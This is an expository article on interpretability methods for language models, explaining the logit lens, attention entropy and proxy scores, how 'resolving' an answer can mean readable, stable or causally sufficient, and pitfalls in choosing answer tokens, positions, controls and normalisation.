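# Logit-lens proxy scores and attention entropy as measures of where language models resolve their answers

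## What it means for a layer to resolve an answer

A large language model is a program that continues text one small piece at a time. Given "The capital of France is", it scores every piece that could come next, and a competent model gives " Paris" the highest score. The computation passes through a stack of layers, often a few dozen, each of which revises the output of the previous layer. Interpretability researchers, who study how these models work internally, want to know at which layer the model arrives at the answer.

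Two measurements that take little compute are used to study where a model resolves an answer. The logit lens applies the model's output step to its internal state after a given layer, as if no layers remained. Researchers usually reduce the result to one number per layer, called a proxy score, such as the rank of the answer. Attention entropy measures how widely a layer spreads its attention over the text so far. Both give a curve over the layers. Whether a bend in that curve shows where the model resolved the answer depends on what "resolved" means, and the word has at least three meanings, which can correspond to three different layers.

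### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. "The capital of France is" is split into five tokens: "The", " capital", " of", " France" and " is". The space before a word is part of that word's token, so " Paris" and "Paris" are different tokens.

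An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (1,600 of them in the largest GPT-2). From then on the model keeps one vector at each token position, and every layer adds something to it. This running vector is the residual stream. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, slightly simplified, the update at one position is

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + A(ℓ) + M(ℓ)

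where h(ℓ) is the vector after layer ℓ, A(ℓ) is the output of that layer's attention and M(ℓ) the output of its feed-forward block. The final vector is therefore the embedding plus everything that any layer has added. Strictly speaking no layer overwrites anything: a later layer can cancel an earlier contribution only by adding its opposite.

Only attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel. A head computes a query vector for the current position, and a key vector and a value vector for that position and each earlier one. It cannot use later positions. The dot product of the query with each key, divided by the square root of the head's dimension, gives each position a score. The softmax function (exponentiate each score, then divide by the sum) turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1. The head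 averages the values using these weights, multiplies the result by another matrix, and adds it to the residual stream.

In "The capital of France is", the vector at the last position, " is", encodes only that token and its place in the sequence before the first layer. It is identical to the vector at the same position in "The capital of Italy is", so no method could find Paris in it. A head in some layer has to attend to " France", or to a position that already has information from " France", and move that information to " is". If one head puts a weight of 0.96 on " France" and 0.01 on each of the other four tokens, what it adds at " is" comes almost entirely from the vector at " France".

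The feed-forward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, compare this to looking something up in a memory: the first matrix holds patterns to detect, and the second holds the vectors to add when those patterns occur. So a head might bring "France" to the last position, where an MLP detects "capital of" and "France" together and adds a vector that favours " Paris". Or an MLP might do the lookup earlier, at " France" itself, and a head might then copy the result to the last position.

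After the last layer the model applies a final normalisation, which rescales the vector to a standard size (in some models after subtracting its mean). It applies similar normalisations before each block, which the formula above leaves out. It then multiplies by the unembedding matrix, which yields one number per vocabulary token, the token's logit. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u))

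In a vocabulary of three tokens with logits 12, 10 and 8, the probabilities are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Logits of 112, 110 and 108 would give the same probabilities, because these depend only on the differences between logits.

The residual stream vector has the same number of dimensions at every layer, so this output step can process the vector from layer 5 as well as the one from the last layer, but the result may not be meaningful.

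### Entropy and KL divergence

Shannon entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is: H = −Σ p log₂ p, in bits. Attention weights add up to 1, so the formula applies to them directly. For the five tokens of the prompt, even weights and the concentrated weights above give:

- Weights of 0.2 on all five: H = 5 × 0.2 × log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits.
- Weights of 0.96 on " France" and 0.01 on the rest: H = 0.057 + 0.266 = 0.32 bits.

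One can also compute the entropy of the next-token probabilities, where a low value means a confident prediction. This distribution is different from a head's attention weights, so a head may concentrate its attention on a single position while the prediction is still highly uncertain.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ P log₂(P/Q), measures how far a distribution Q departs from a distribution P. For example, the model's final distribution P might put 0.9 on " Paris" and 0.1 on everything else, while the distribution Q decoded from a middle layer puts 0.5 on each.

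- D(P‖Q) = 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 bits.
- D(Q‖P) = 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.1) = 0.74 bits.

KL divergence generally changes when its two distributions are swapped, so it is not a distance. This asymmetry has caused confusion since the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*. The post first described GPT-2's predictions as jumping away from the input at the first layer and then converging smoothly on the output. After readers objected, nostalgebraist added a section calling that picture misleading. The jump was still present but far smaller when the input, rather than the output, was the reference point.

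### Readable, stable, causally sufficient

For a given prompt, position (here the last one) and answer token, the answer is *readable* at a layer if a stated decoding method, applied to the state there, yields that token. The layers at which an answer is readable can depend heavily on the method. In one example, Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, ran "The capital of France is" through Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 32 layers, and decoded the state at each layer in three ways. The logit lens reached " Paris" around layer 24 or 25. So did their own method, Geometric Lens, which runs the state through the remaining layers but lets the position attend only to itself. Patchscopes, which inserts the state into a different prompt and lets a model continue from there, gave " Paris" from layer 6 onward, about 18 layers earlier. Because Patchscopes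 processes the state further in a different context, it may have computed the answer at layer 6 from information in the state, rather than decoding an answer that was already there.

The answer is *stable* from a layer onward if the method yields it at that layer and every later one. It cannot become stable before it is first readable, but it may do so much later, or never. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B, a 16-layer model from Meta, eight worked examples all labelled "cat", followed by a description of a dog. At layers 9 to 11 the logit lens ranked "dog" above "cat" in about 100% of cases, but by layer 14 it did so in none. With balanced labels the figure also fell, but only to 49%. The drop is clear, but the 100% is weaker evidence than it looks, because Liu's accuracy measure counts only items whose right answer is "dog". A layer at which the lens ranked "dog" above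 "cat" regardless of the description would score just as well.

Testing for *causal sufficiency* requires an experiment. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) explain the idea in *PatchLens* with two prompts: "The Eiffel Tower is in", which a model continues with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which it continues with "Rome". Researchers run the Colosseum prompt but replace the state at one layer and position with the state from the Eiffel Tower run, which is called activation patching. If the model now outputs "Paris", the substituted state was causally sufficient for that answer in the new context.

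A sufficient state need not contain the answer. Replacing the vector for " France" with the vector for " Italy" before the first layer changes the output to " Rome", but this is equivalent to editing the prompt. Even at the last position, a state may hold only the information from which later layers compute the answer. After the last layer, copying the state at the last position always succeeds because that state fully determines the output, so the informative quantity is the earliest layer at which copying succeeds.

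A hypothetical example shows how the three senses can differ. A ten-layer model completes the France prompt with " Paris" and the Italy prompt with " Rome". At each layer, a researcher decodes the state at the last position in the France run, then copies that state into the Italy run.

| Layer | Top token decoded in the France run | Output of the Italy run after copying |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | " the" | " Rome" |
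| 4 | " Paris" | " Rome" |
| 5 | " Lyon" | " Rome" |
| 6–7 | " Paris" | " Rome" |
| 8–10 | " Paris" | " Paris" |

" Paris" is first readable at layer 4, stable from layer 6 and causally sufficient from layer 8. A head in layer 8 that attends to the name of the country could explain the gap between the last two. In the France run, the head attends to " France" and reinforces " Paris". When the state from that run is copied into the Italy run at layer 7, the same head attends to " Italy" and changes the output back to " Rome". Stability is measured in a run where the whole context agrees with the answer, while copying puts the state into a context that disagrees with it. In a model without that head, " Paris" could even be causally sufficient before it is readable. The state at layer 3 might hold "capital" and "France" in a form that later layers can use, so copying it would produce " Paris"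 even though the decoder still gave " the" at that layer.

Real models show gaps of this kind. In *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026), copying only the attention output of layer 39 from a mismatched run shifted the lens readout toward that run, but the model newly produced the answer predicted from that run in only 1 of 80 pairs. When the whole residual stream was copied at the same layer, it did so in 29. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) offers a cleaner case, because the right mechanism for nested brackets can be computed exactly. Nesting depth, distance and the identity of the next bracket to close were all decodable from the model. Erasing depth and distance from the residual stream hardly affected performance, while blocking attention to the matching opening bracket destroyed it. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) finds a similar separation during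 training. Information was readable early, but in 43 of 48 combinations of model and training stage, interventions had no effect distinguishable from chance. Such null results may also mean that the interventions were too weak.

*The Shape of Wisdom* (2026) and *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* (2025) both report an "onset" layer, but they measure different things. *The Shape of Wisdom* locates onset with a readability curve, which in Llama-3.1-8B climbs from 32% at layer 14 to 71% at layer 15. *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* uses the rate at which copied states flip the model's output. Because the first method concerns decoding and the second concerns causation, there is no reason to expect them to give the same layer.

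### The correct answer and the model's answer

So far "the answer" has meant " Paris", which is both the correct token and the model's output. When a model errs, these are different tokens, and a rank plot can follow either one. The plots in *interpreting GPT* follow the model's final choice. That curve always ends at rank 1 because the token is chosen by its rank at the last layer, so its convergence doesn't show that the model is right. The correct token's curve need not end at rank 1, and may rise, peak and fall again.

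Ma and Wolfinger give an example in which the model's answer differs from the correct one. Their prompt describes a fictional world where Marseille and Lyon have exchanged names, then asks for the city of the Louvre. The correct answer is still Paris, but the model's final prediction is " Lyon". Under Geometric Lens, " Paris" ranks first at a middle layer and then loses that rank, while under the logit lens it never ranks first. A reader tracking " Lyon" would see late convergence, while one tracking " Paris" would see an answer appear and then disappear.

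When a model fails to give the correct answer, that answer is often still readable in its middle layers. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) asked eight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters factual questions and examined the cases where the first token of the correct answer was not the top prediction. In 23% to 42% of these failures, depending on the model, the logit lens could read that token in the middle layers. Their criterion is fairly lenient, since the token only has to score higher than up to eight decoys, which are answers to other questions of the same type, and need not rank first in the whole vocabulary. A decoder they trained for the task met the criterion in 27% to 31% of the failures, compared with 10% to 15% for a control trained on random labels, so chance explains some of the effect but not all. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) reports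 the same pattern when models count the letters in a word, with the correct count present inside the model but suppressed by late layers.

Averaging over a test set makes the ambiguity worse. If a model gets 60% of the questions right, the curves for the correct token and the model's final token are the same on those questions but differ on the other 40%. Readers can't interpret an average curve unless they know which token it tracks.

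The token to track and the meaning of "resolved" depend on how the layer will be used. Explaining an error requires checking whether the correct answer was ever readable and, if so, at which layer it lost its lead. Saving computation by skipping the remaining layers requires finding the layer from which the model's own answer stays the same, even if that answer is wrong. Changing an answer by intervening inside the model requires a layer where altering the state still alters the output, and only a causal test can find it.

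## Choosing the answer tokens and the position to read

The logit lens gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, at every layer and every position of the prompt. To reduce these scores to one curve, a researcher has to decide which tokens count as the answer, which tokens they are compared with, and where in the prompt to read. In a large model, a different choice can make the answer seem to be resolved thirty layers earlier or later, and the resulting curve may look just as clean.

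### The whole vocabulary or a closed set

Ranking the answer against the whole vocabulary is a demanding test. In the middle layers, common words often take the top ranks whatever the prompt is about, so an answer can score higher than every plausible alternative and still rank below these words. In *Contrastive Projection*, Tuomi (2026) applied the logit lens to Phi-2 on "The hot dog was" and "The cold dog was", and the top tokens in the middle layers for both prompts were words like "not", "more" and "made".

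Ranking only a closed set of answers, such as A/B/C/D or yes/no, excludes them. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, ranked only the option letters to find the layer where a model settles on an answer to a multiple-choice question. But one letter always ranks first, even at a layer whose state has nothing to do with the question. An accuracy curve should therefore be reported with its chance level, which is 25% for four options and 50% for yes/no. Before the layer where the ranking settled, accuracy was between 23% and 32% in 14 of their 16 combinations of model and dataset. They used 100 questions per dataset, and guessing on 100 four-option questions gives between about 17% and 33% in 19 cases out of 20, so those accuracies show no sign of an answer. Mistral-7B's 45% on one dataset is too high to be guessing.

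Selecting questions that a model gets wrong can push its starting accuracy below chance. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, chose four-option reading questions that Google's 34-layer Gemma-3-4B got right in one language and wrong in another. Accuracy in the failing language was 10%. Copying in a state from an unrelated question raised it to 26%, about the 25% expected from random answers. A state from the same question in the successful language raised it to 71% at layer 17.

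A ranking within the set also hides how much probability the set has altogether. In this invented example, C wins equally clearly at both layers:

| Layer | A | B | C | D | Whole set | C's share of the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.00003 | 0.00001 | 0.00006 | 50% |
| 25 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 50% |

At layer 5 the lens assigns almost all the probability to tokens that aren't option letters, so C's lead there may be an artifact of the readout. Reporting the option letters' total probability beside their ranking shows how little they receive.

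A high total probability on the answer tokens doesn't mean their ranking is right either. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (Dimofte, Bau and colleagues, 2026) measured the total probability on direction words while models reasoned about moving through a grid. It used the Jacobian lens, a version of the logit lens corrected for how later layers typically transform a state. In GPT-OSS-20B this total peaked at layer 15, but the highest-scoring of the four moves there matched the model's current choice only 26.6% of the time (chance is 25%). A linear classifier trained on states from that layer reached 80% at the positions with the highest totals. The model was evidently processing directions at that layer, but the lens could not show which one it favoured.

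### Which forms count as the answer

The model should produce " D", with a leading space, if the prompt ends with "Answer:", and "D" if the prompt ends with "Answer: " and a trailing space. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared the two conventions on 15 models. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, attaching the space to the letter improved accuracy by 0.1 to 2.5 percentage points, enough to change which model ranked first. On another benchmark, one model gained more than 11 points.

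When the wrong form of the answer is tracked, the model answers correctly but the tracked token has a low probability even at the last layer. The remedy is to let the model write its answer, tokenise that text, and check that the tracked token is the one it produced. This matters most for chat models, which may open with "Sure" or "The" before they name an option. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token scores heavily misrepresented the answers such models went on to write, and *Look at the Text* (2024) illustrates the mismatch with Llama2-7b-Chat.

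One can also add up the scores of several forms of the answer. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) counts a word as given, in lower case, capitalised and in upper case, each with and without a leading space. Synonyms are harder to handle because the unembedding matrix has a separate row for each token, so token scores can miss what near-synonyms and translations have in common (*Sparse Readout Prism*, 2026). *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) sums probability over synonyms in 13 languages and applies a threshold of 0.1 to limit false matches. Longer lists make false matches more likely because each accepted form is another chance to score well. *Silent Dissent* (2026) deals with this by subtracting the score of a control entity that has no role in the question.

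Leaving out forms of the answer can also distort the score when it is a margin over the strongest competing token. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) subtract the highest logit of any other token in the vocabulary from the answer's logit. If the answer is "Yes", then "yes" counts as a competing token, and the margin can be close to zero even when nearly all the probability is on these two forms.

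In multiple-choice questions, an option's letter and its content are also different answers. If option C is "Paris", the model may have the answer "Paris" available well before it links it to the letter C, and a curve for the letter will show only the later step. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal acknowledge that their analysis ignores forms such as "b", "second" and "B)", which intermediate layers might rank higher. Tracking " Paris" alongside " C" is an easy check, though " Paris" also appears in the prompt and may score well for that reason alone.

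### The same answer in another language

*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known case of an answer first appearing in an unexpected form. The researchers gave Llama-2, whose training text was about 90% English, prompts with four worked translations and a fifth word to translate, such as French "fleur" into Chinese. At the last position, they tracked the Chinese word 花 and the English "flower", which the prompt never mentions. In the 80-layer model, neither had noticeable probability in the first 40 layers. English dominated from layer 41 to layer 70, and Chinese dominated from layer 71 on. Someone tracking only the Chinese word would therefore place the answer about thirty layers later than someone who also accepted the English one.

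Wendler and colleagues proposed that the middle layers represent concepts, and that these representations lie closer to English tokens than to others. They did not conclude that the model translates into English and then into Chinese.

Later work suggests that the English phase is less general. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, found it weaker in Aya-23 and weaker still in Apertus, two models trained on more multilingual text. Its measured strength also depends on the method. On open-ended questions, the plain logit lens assigned more probability to English than did either a lens with a trained correction or a method that compares states with clusters for each language. None of the three methods is known to be the correct one.

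Qian and Scherrer used interventions to test the order in which the model settles the output language and the content. They took sentences that Gemma-3-4B translated well in one direction and badly in another, and copied the last-position state from the good run into the bad one. When the good run was translating into English, copying at layers 15 and 16 switched the output to English, and a state from an unrelated sentence worked just as well. Copying from the same sentence began to improve the content only at layer 17, and the model settled on a specific language other than English around layer 24. If the model first composed its answer in English, we would not expect the switch to English to come before the content. In practice, it is better to plot the English and target-language forms of the answer as separate curves, because adding them together hides the shift from one to the other.

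### Answers longer than one token

Many answers take several tokens, and the usual shortcut is to score only the first. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) accept "Wash" for "Washington" in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. Mann and colleagues use the first content token of the reference answer and take the best score when several answers are accepted.

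The shortcut fails when answers start with the same token. Suppose a model gives " New" a probability of 0.5 and " Boston" 0.4. After " New", it gives " York" 0.6 and " Orleans" 0.3.

| Answer | First-token score | Full-string probability |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 |
| New Orleans | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 |
| Boston | 0.4 | 0.40 |

New York and New Orleans share a first token, so their first-token scores are identical at every layer and can't distinguish them. Scoring only the first token also ranks both above Boston, the most probable answer. A margin of exactly zero between two candidates at every layer reveals the problem, but there is no such warning when only one answer is tracked. In an example from *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026), which develops a lens for longer expressions, the only clue to the concept in the readout is "black".

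Researchers can filter out collisions, where two candidate answers share a token. Wendler and colleagues dropped "photographier" because it shares the token "photo" with English "photograph", and *Silent Dissent* removes any token that two candidate entities have in common. This filtering does not catch tokens that could also begin a word outside the candidate list. For example, Wendler and colleagues add up the probability of every token that could start "flower", including "f" and "fl", but some of that probability may belong to "fruit" or "flag".

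Scoring the full string is more exact than scoring only its first token. Rana multiplies the probabilities of a word's tokens and requires the word to end there, which excludes "Parisian" when the answer is "Paris". This works well for the model's output but is awkward for a middle layer, because the state at the last prompt position gives scores for only the next token. To score " York", one has to append " New" to the prompt and read at the new position, where every layer has already had " New" as input. Rana uses the full string for the output and the first token for the logit lens.

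The other solution is to change the questions. Making them multiple choice reduces every answer to one token, but the curve then tracks the option letter. Keeping only questions with single-token answers, as *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) does, avoids this but favours common words and well-represented languages. In Wendler and colleagues' word lists, for example, all the Chinese words were single tokens by design, compared with 55% of the French words and 13% of the Russian ones.

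### Which position to read

Most studies read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, because the model predicts the first token of its answer there. If all prompts end in the same template, such as "Answer:", the states are also easy to compare across questions. But the last position may receive the answer, or the facts behind it, from earlier positions.

Geva and colleagues traced this in GPT-2 and GPT-J with prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which continues with "Apple". They blocked attention from the last position to selected earlier ones, a few layers at a time. Blocking attention to the subject's name in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. They also applied the output step to the state at the last token of the name, and in the later layers close to half of the top 50 tokens were related to the subject, far more than at other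 positions. Information about the company had accumulated at its name, and attention then moved the relevant part to the end of the prompt.

A curve read at the last position therefore shows when the answer arrives there, but may miss the earlier computation that produced it. Zahedi and colleagues give the two-step example "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In Gemma-3-4B, the Jacobian lens shows "Texas" at the last position at layer 25, and then "Austin". On questions of this kind, however, the state or country was readable at the city's name from as early as layer 7. Swapping in a different state or country at the city's name redirected the answer in 92% to 98% of cases, whereas the model did not use this information at the last position. Reading only the last position would date the first step far too late.

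When the prompt states the fact, for instance that a dog is called Pepper, the information stays where it was stated, so the subject's name is not always the right alternative position to read. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) ran the same prompt with "Rocky" in place of "Pepper" and copied states between the runs. Copying at the dog's name recovered the whole effect until the late layers, while copying at the word "dog" in the question recovered none of it.

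When applied at an earlier position, the lens mostly shows what the model expects to come next *at that position*. Tuomi found that Phi-2's late layers gave "is" at "Japan" in both "The capital of Japan" and "The currency of Japan". Subtracting one prompt's hidden state from the other's cancelled this shared prediction and left words for places on one side and words for money on the other. So an answer's absence from the top ranks at an earlier token is weak evidence that the state lacks it.

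Dimofte and colleagues sort the usual rules for choosing a position into three types: a fixed position such as the last token, a position tied to the content such as the end of a name, and an average or maximum over many positions. They warn that a poor choice can make a signal look absent, and in their grid task the position mattered more than the layer. Searching all positions for the best score is a risky default because a 30-token prompt and 34 layers give 1,020 combinations of position and layer, any of which could score well by chance. A researcher who does search needs to test the chosen position on questions not used to choose it.

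### Control prompts

Three kinds of control prompt are worth preparing before looking at any curve.

- **The question removed.** The template and the options stay, and the question goes. Any preference that remains cannot come from the question. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal describe a 2021 method by Zhao and colleagues that feeds the model an empty input such as "N/A" to measure its bias towards certain labels, for example the label of the last worked example. Correcting for the bias recovered up to 30 percentage points of accuracy. For a layer curve the control has to run at every layer, as the bias may differ between them.
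- **The options shuffled.** Each question appears several times, with the right answer under each letter equally often. A layer that always prefers C then scores exactly 25%. Without shuffling, it would score 40% on a test where C happens to be right 40% of the time. Liu's "dog" experiment had this weakness in its extreme form.
- **A matched prompt with a different answer.** For "The capital of France is" this could be "The capital of Italy is". If " Paris" scores equally well at layer 12 in both, the score reflects a general preference for well-known capitals. The difference between the two runs is the part that depends on France.

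Matched prompts should have the same number of tokens and differ only in the word under study, which should preferably not be the first word. In Phi-2, the state at the first token is about twenty times as large as the others at layer 8, so a small difference there has a disproportionate effect. When Tuomi compared "The hot dog was" with "The cold dog was", the best food word ranked 3 at layer 20. It fell to 12 when the second prompt began with "the" instead of "The".

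## Computing the logit lens and a score for each layer

Once the answer tokens, the position and the control prompts are chosen, the computation takes a few lines of code. In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist applied the logit lens to the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, using part of the abstract of the GPT-3 paper as input. The first plots showed the top-scoring token at every second layer. Early predictions were often wrong but plausible. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", an early prediction was "oreceptor", which later changed to the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", an early prediction was "million" and the final prediction was a comma, where the abstract has "billion".

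Other plots showed a number instead of the top token. One gave the rank of the model's final choice at each layer, which was usually close to the top by the middle of the network. Another gave the KL divergence between each layer's distribution and the final one. A commenter on the post later pointed out that a paper on BERT, an older Google language model, had introduced essentially the same technique a few months earlier.

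In another example, nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a text that mentioned what people sometimes mean when they say "plasma", and then repeated the words "when people say". The model correctly predicted "plasma", but the word reached a good rank only in the last layers. At the position where "plasma" first occurred, the token itself kept an unusually good rank through the later layers. nostalgebraist guessed that early layers preserve rare tokens so that later layers can copy them, but noted that "G" and "PT" in the other passage did not fit this explanation.

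### From a state to a distribution

The computation has four steps.

1. Run the prompt through the model once and save the residual stream vector h(ℓ) at the chosen position after each layer ℓ.
2. Apply the model's final normalisation to each saved vector. In many recent models this is RMS normalisation, which divides the vector by its root mean square (the square root of the average squared entry) and then multiplies each entry by a learned number, its gain.
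3. Multiply the result by the unembedding matrix W_U to get the logits.
4. Apply softmax.

In one line:

p(ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(h(ℓ)))

The logit lens applies the model's final normalisation at every layer, even though each layer also has its own. *TriLens* (2026), which uses the entropy of the resulting distributions to detect errors, also applies the same formula separately to the outputs of each layer's attention and MLP. Because the normalisation rescales every vector to a standard size, a tiny attention or MLP output then looks as strong as a large one.

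The final state is h(ℓ) plus everything the later layers add, so applying the lens at layer ℓ is equivalent to running the model with those additions set to zero. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) uses this equivalence to extend the method to Leela, a chess-playing transformer. Leela normalises the residual stream after each addition, so its final state is not a plain sum and the formula above does not apply. The paper instead sets the later layers' outputs to zero but keeps the later normalisations, without their learned biases.

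Models are not trained to predict tokens with their later layers removed. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the logit lens systematically gives certain tokens more probability than the final layer does. Trained corrections can reduce this bias.

A model small enough to compute by hand shows what the normalisation does. It has twelve layers, a two-dimensional residual stream and a vocabulary of three tokens, with unembedding vectors (2, 0) for " Paris", (0, 2) for " Lyon" and (1, 1) for " the". It uses RMS normalisation without a learned gain. At the last position, the residual stream is (0.6, 0.8) after layer 4, (3, 4) after layer 8 and (8, 6) after layer 12.

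At layer 4 the root mean square is √((0.36 + 0.64)/2) = 0.71, so the normalised state is (0.85, 1.13). The logits are 1.70 for " Paris", 2.26 for " Lyon" and 1.98 for " the", and the probabilities are 0.24, 0.43 and 0.32. The state at layer 8 is five times as long and points in the same direction, so the lens gives the same distribution, with " Paris" last. At layer 12 the ratio of the state's two numbers is reversed, so " Paris" has the highest probability, 0.43, and " Lyon" has the lowest, 0.24.

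Without the normalisation, the score for " Paris" is 1.2 at layer 4, 6 at layer 8 and 16 at layer 12. The rise from 1.2 to 6 comes entirely from the vector getting longer, so the scores make progress towards " Paris" look steadier than it is.

### Why an unfinished state is readable

The output step can often decode a middle layer's state, although the design of a transformer doesn't guarantee it. nostalgebraist gave two reasons why it often can. First, the residual connection means that each layer adds to the state it receives, so a direction that means " Paris" at one layer will tend to mean the same at the next unless training favours changing it. Second, weight decay, which penalises the squared size of a model's weights during training, favours spreading a change over many layers, so the state should move gradually towards its final form. For example, if a computation needs a total change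 of 1 and the penalty is the sum of the squares of each layer's share, making the change in one layer gives a penalty of 1, while splitting it equally across ten layers gives 10 × 0.1² = 0.1.

These are tendencies, and the post describes how they could fail. A model could rotate its state at each layer and adjust the next layer's weights to match. It would perform the same computation as before and lose no information, but the lens would give nonsense. In the small model, a quarter turn takes (8, 6) to (−6, 8). The original unembedding vectors then put " Lyon" first and " Paris" last, although unembedding vectors turned in the same way would give the original logits. A layer would have to add (−14, 2) to make this turn. That vector is longer than the state itself, and weight decay discourages updates of that size.

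A hidden state that the logit lens can't decode may still contain the answer. Models vary in how far they use the same set of directions from layer to layer, and this has to be measured. In a 2021 update, nostalgebraist reported trying the lens on other models, including GPT-Neo and CTRL, and finding that a modified decoder made some of them much easier to interpret.

### Checking the last layer

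After the last layer, the lens has no remaining layers to skip, so its output must match the model's real output. Confirming this match is the main check on the code, and it takes little enough compute to run on every prompt, as Rana does. It catches a missing normalisation, a wrong matrix or a misread position.

The most common fault to check for is normalising the last state twice. Many researchers load models with Hugging Face's Transformers library, which can return the state after every layer. According to Hugging Face's *Model outputs*, some models normalise the last state before returning it. For example, an older release of the library's GPT-2 code saves the state before each layer runs, then saves the last entry after applying the final normalisation to the last layer's output. The returned list therefore never contains the last layer's raw output, and a loop that applies the lens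 to every entry normalises the last one a second time.

Without a gain, the second pass of RMS normalisation would change nothing, because the vector already has the standard size. With a gain, the second pass applies the model's learned multipliers again. Suppose the small model had a gain of 1 on the first number and 1.2 on the second. The first normalisation would turn the ratio 8 : 6 into 8 : 7.2, leaving " Paris" in the lead, and the second would turn it into 8 : 8.64, putting " Lyon" ahead.

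Errors in real models can be as serious. Ruscio and Thompson found that their own submitted version normalised the state twice, which affected every measurement at the final readout. The top token matched the model's real one in only 16% to 88% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 96% to 100% after the correction. Rana's first version had the same fault. *LensLapse* (2026), a browser tool for following lens readouts over the course of training, measured a logit error of up to 0.59, enough to multiply a token's odds relative to a correctly scored token by 1.8.

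Because only the last entry is wrong, the error can be mistaken for a real effect. The curve is smooth up to the second-to-last layer and then jumps or drops, much as it would if the last layer suppressed the answer.

*LensLapse* avoids the problem by capturing each layer's raw output as the model runs and requiring the lens at the last layer to equal the model's logits. In the original software, the difference was exactly zero. In lower-precision copies of 60 training checkpoints, it was at most 0.011, and the top token never changed at the positions tested. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* instead normalises a state only if it has not already been normalised. Code that relies on one library's convention can fail with another. For example, *Hidden State Extraction*, part of the documentation for the high-speed inference library vLLM, specifies that its last-layer states are *not*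 normalised.

The comparison should use the output of the same run. Rana found that evaluating one prompt in different batches at 16-bit precision changed next-token probabilities by a median of 0.003 and by as much as 0.18. Passing the check doesn't show whether the lens works at the middle layers, because a model that rotated its state at every layer and reversed the rotations at the end would also pass.

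### What each score keeps and discards

Proxy scores differ in what they discard. For the small model, taking layer 12 as the final output and measuring entropy and divergence in nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms, equal to 1.44 bits), they are:

| Score | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| " Paris" without normalisation | 1.2 | 6 | 16 |
| Logit of " Paris" | 1.70 | 1.70 | 2.26 |
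| Probability of " Paris" | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| Rank of " Paris" | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Answer margin of " Paris" | −0.57 | −0.57 | 0.28 |
| Entropy | 1.07 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| KL divergence from final output | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0 |

The *answer logit* measures how well the state lines up with the answer's unembedding vector and does not depend on any other token. Since probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, a rise in this score alone cannot show that the answer is more probable than the other tokens.

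*Probability* takes the whole vocabulary into account, but its curve barely moves while a token's probability is close to zero. Rana told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 28-layer model from Alibaba, to answer a question without using the word that was the natural answer. The forbidden word had almost no probability up to layer 21, counting from 0. On questions where the model would otherwise have been very likely to use the word, its average probability at the final layer was 0.86 when the model disobeyed and 0.22 when it complied. When the model complied, the probability peaked around layer 25 and then fell. The curve shows this late divergence well, but it could look just as flat over the first twenty layers for a token that climbed from rank 20,000 to rank 20.

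The negative logarithm of the probability makes such early changes visible. *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference* (Brothers, Tien and colleagues, 2024) used it to follow GPT-2 XL, the same 48-layer model, as it completed 330 English idioms. The median score for the correct word improved at nearly every layer, even on idioms that the model got wrong. On the idioms it got right, most of the improvement came from layers 20 to 38.

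*Rank* also shows early movement, especially on a logarithmic axis, but it doesn't show how far apart the tokens' scores are. A token can rank first with a probability of 0.3 or of 0.999, and two nearly tied tokens can swap ranks at every layer. In the top-token tables of Brothers and colleagues, the leading token for "business as" was "usual" at layer 21, "well" at layer 22 and "usual" again from layer 23 on. Ranks alone cannot show whether the change at layer 22 was a real setback or a near-tie.

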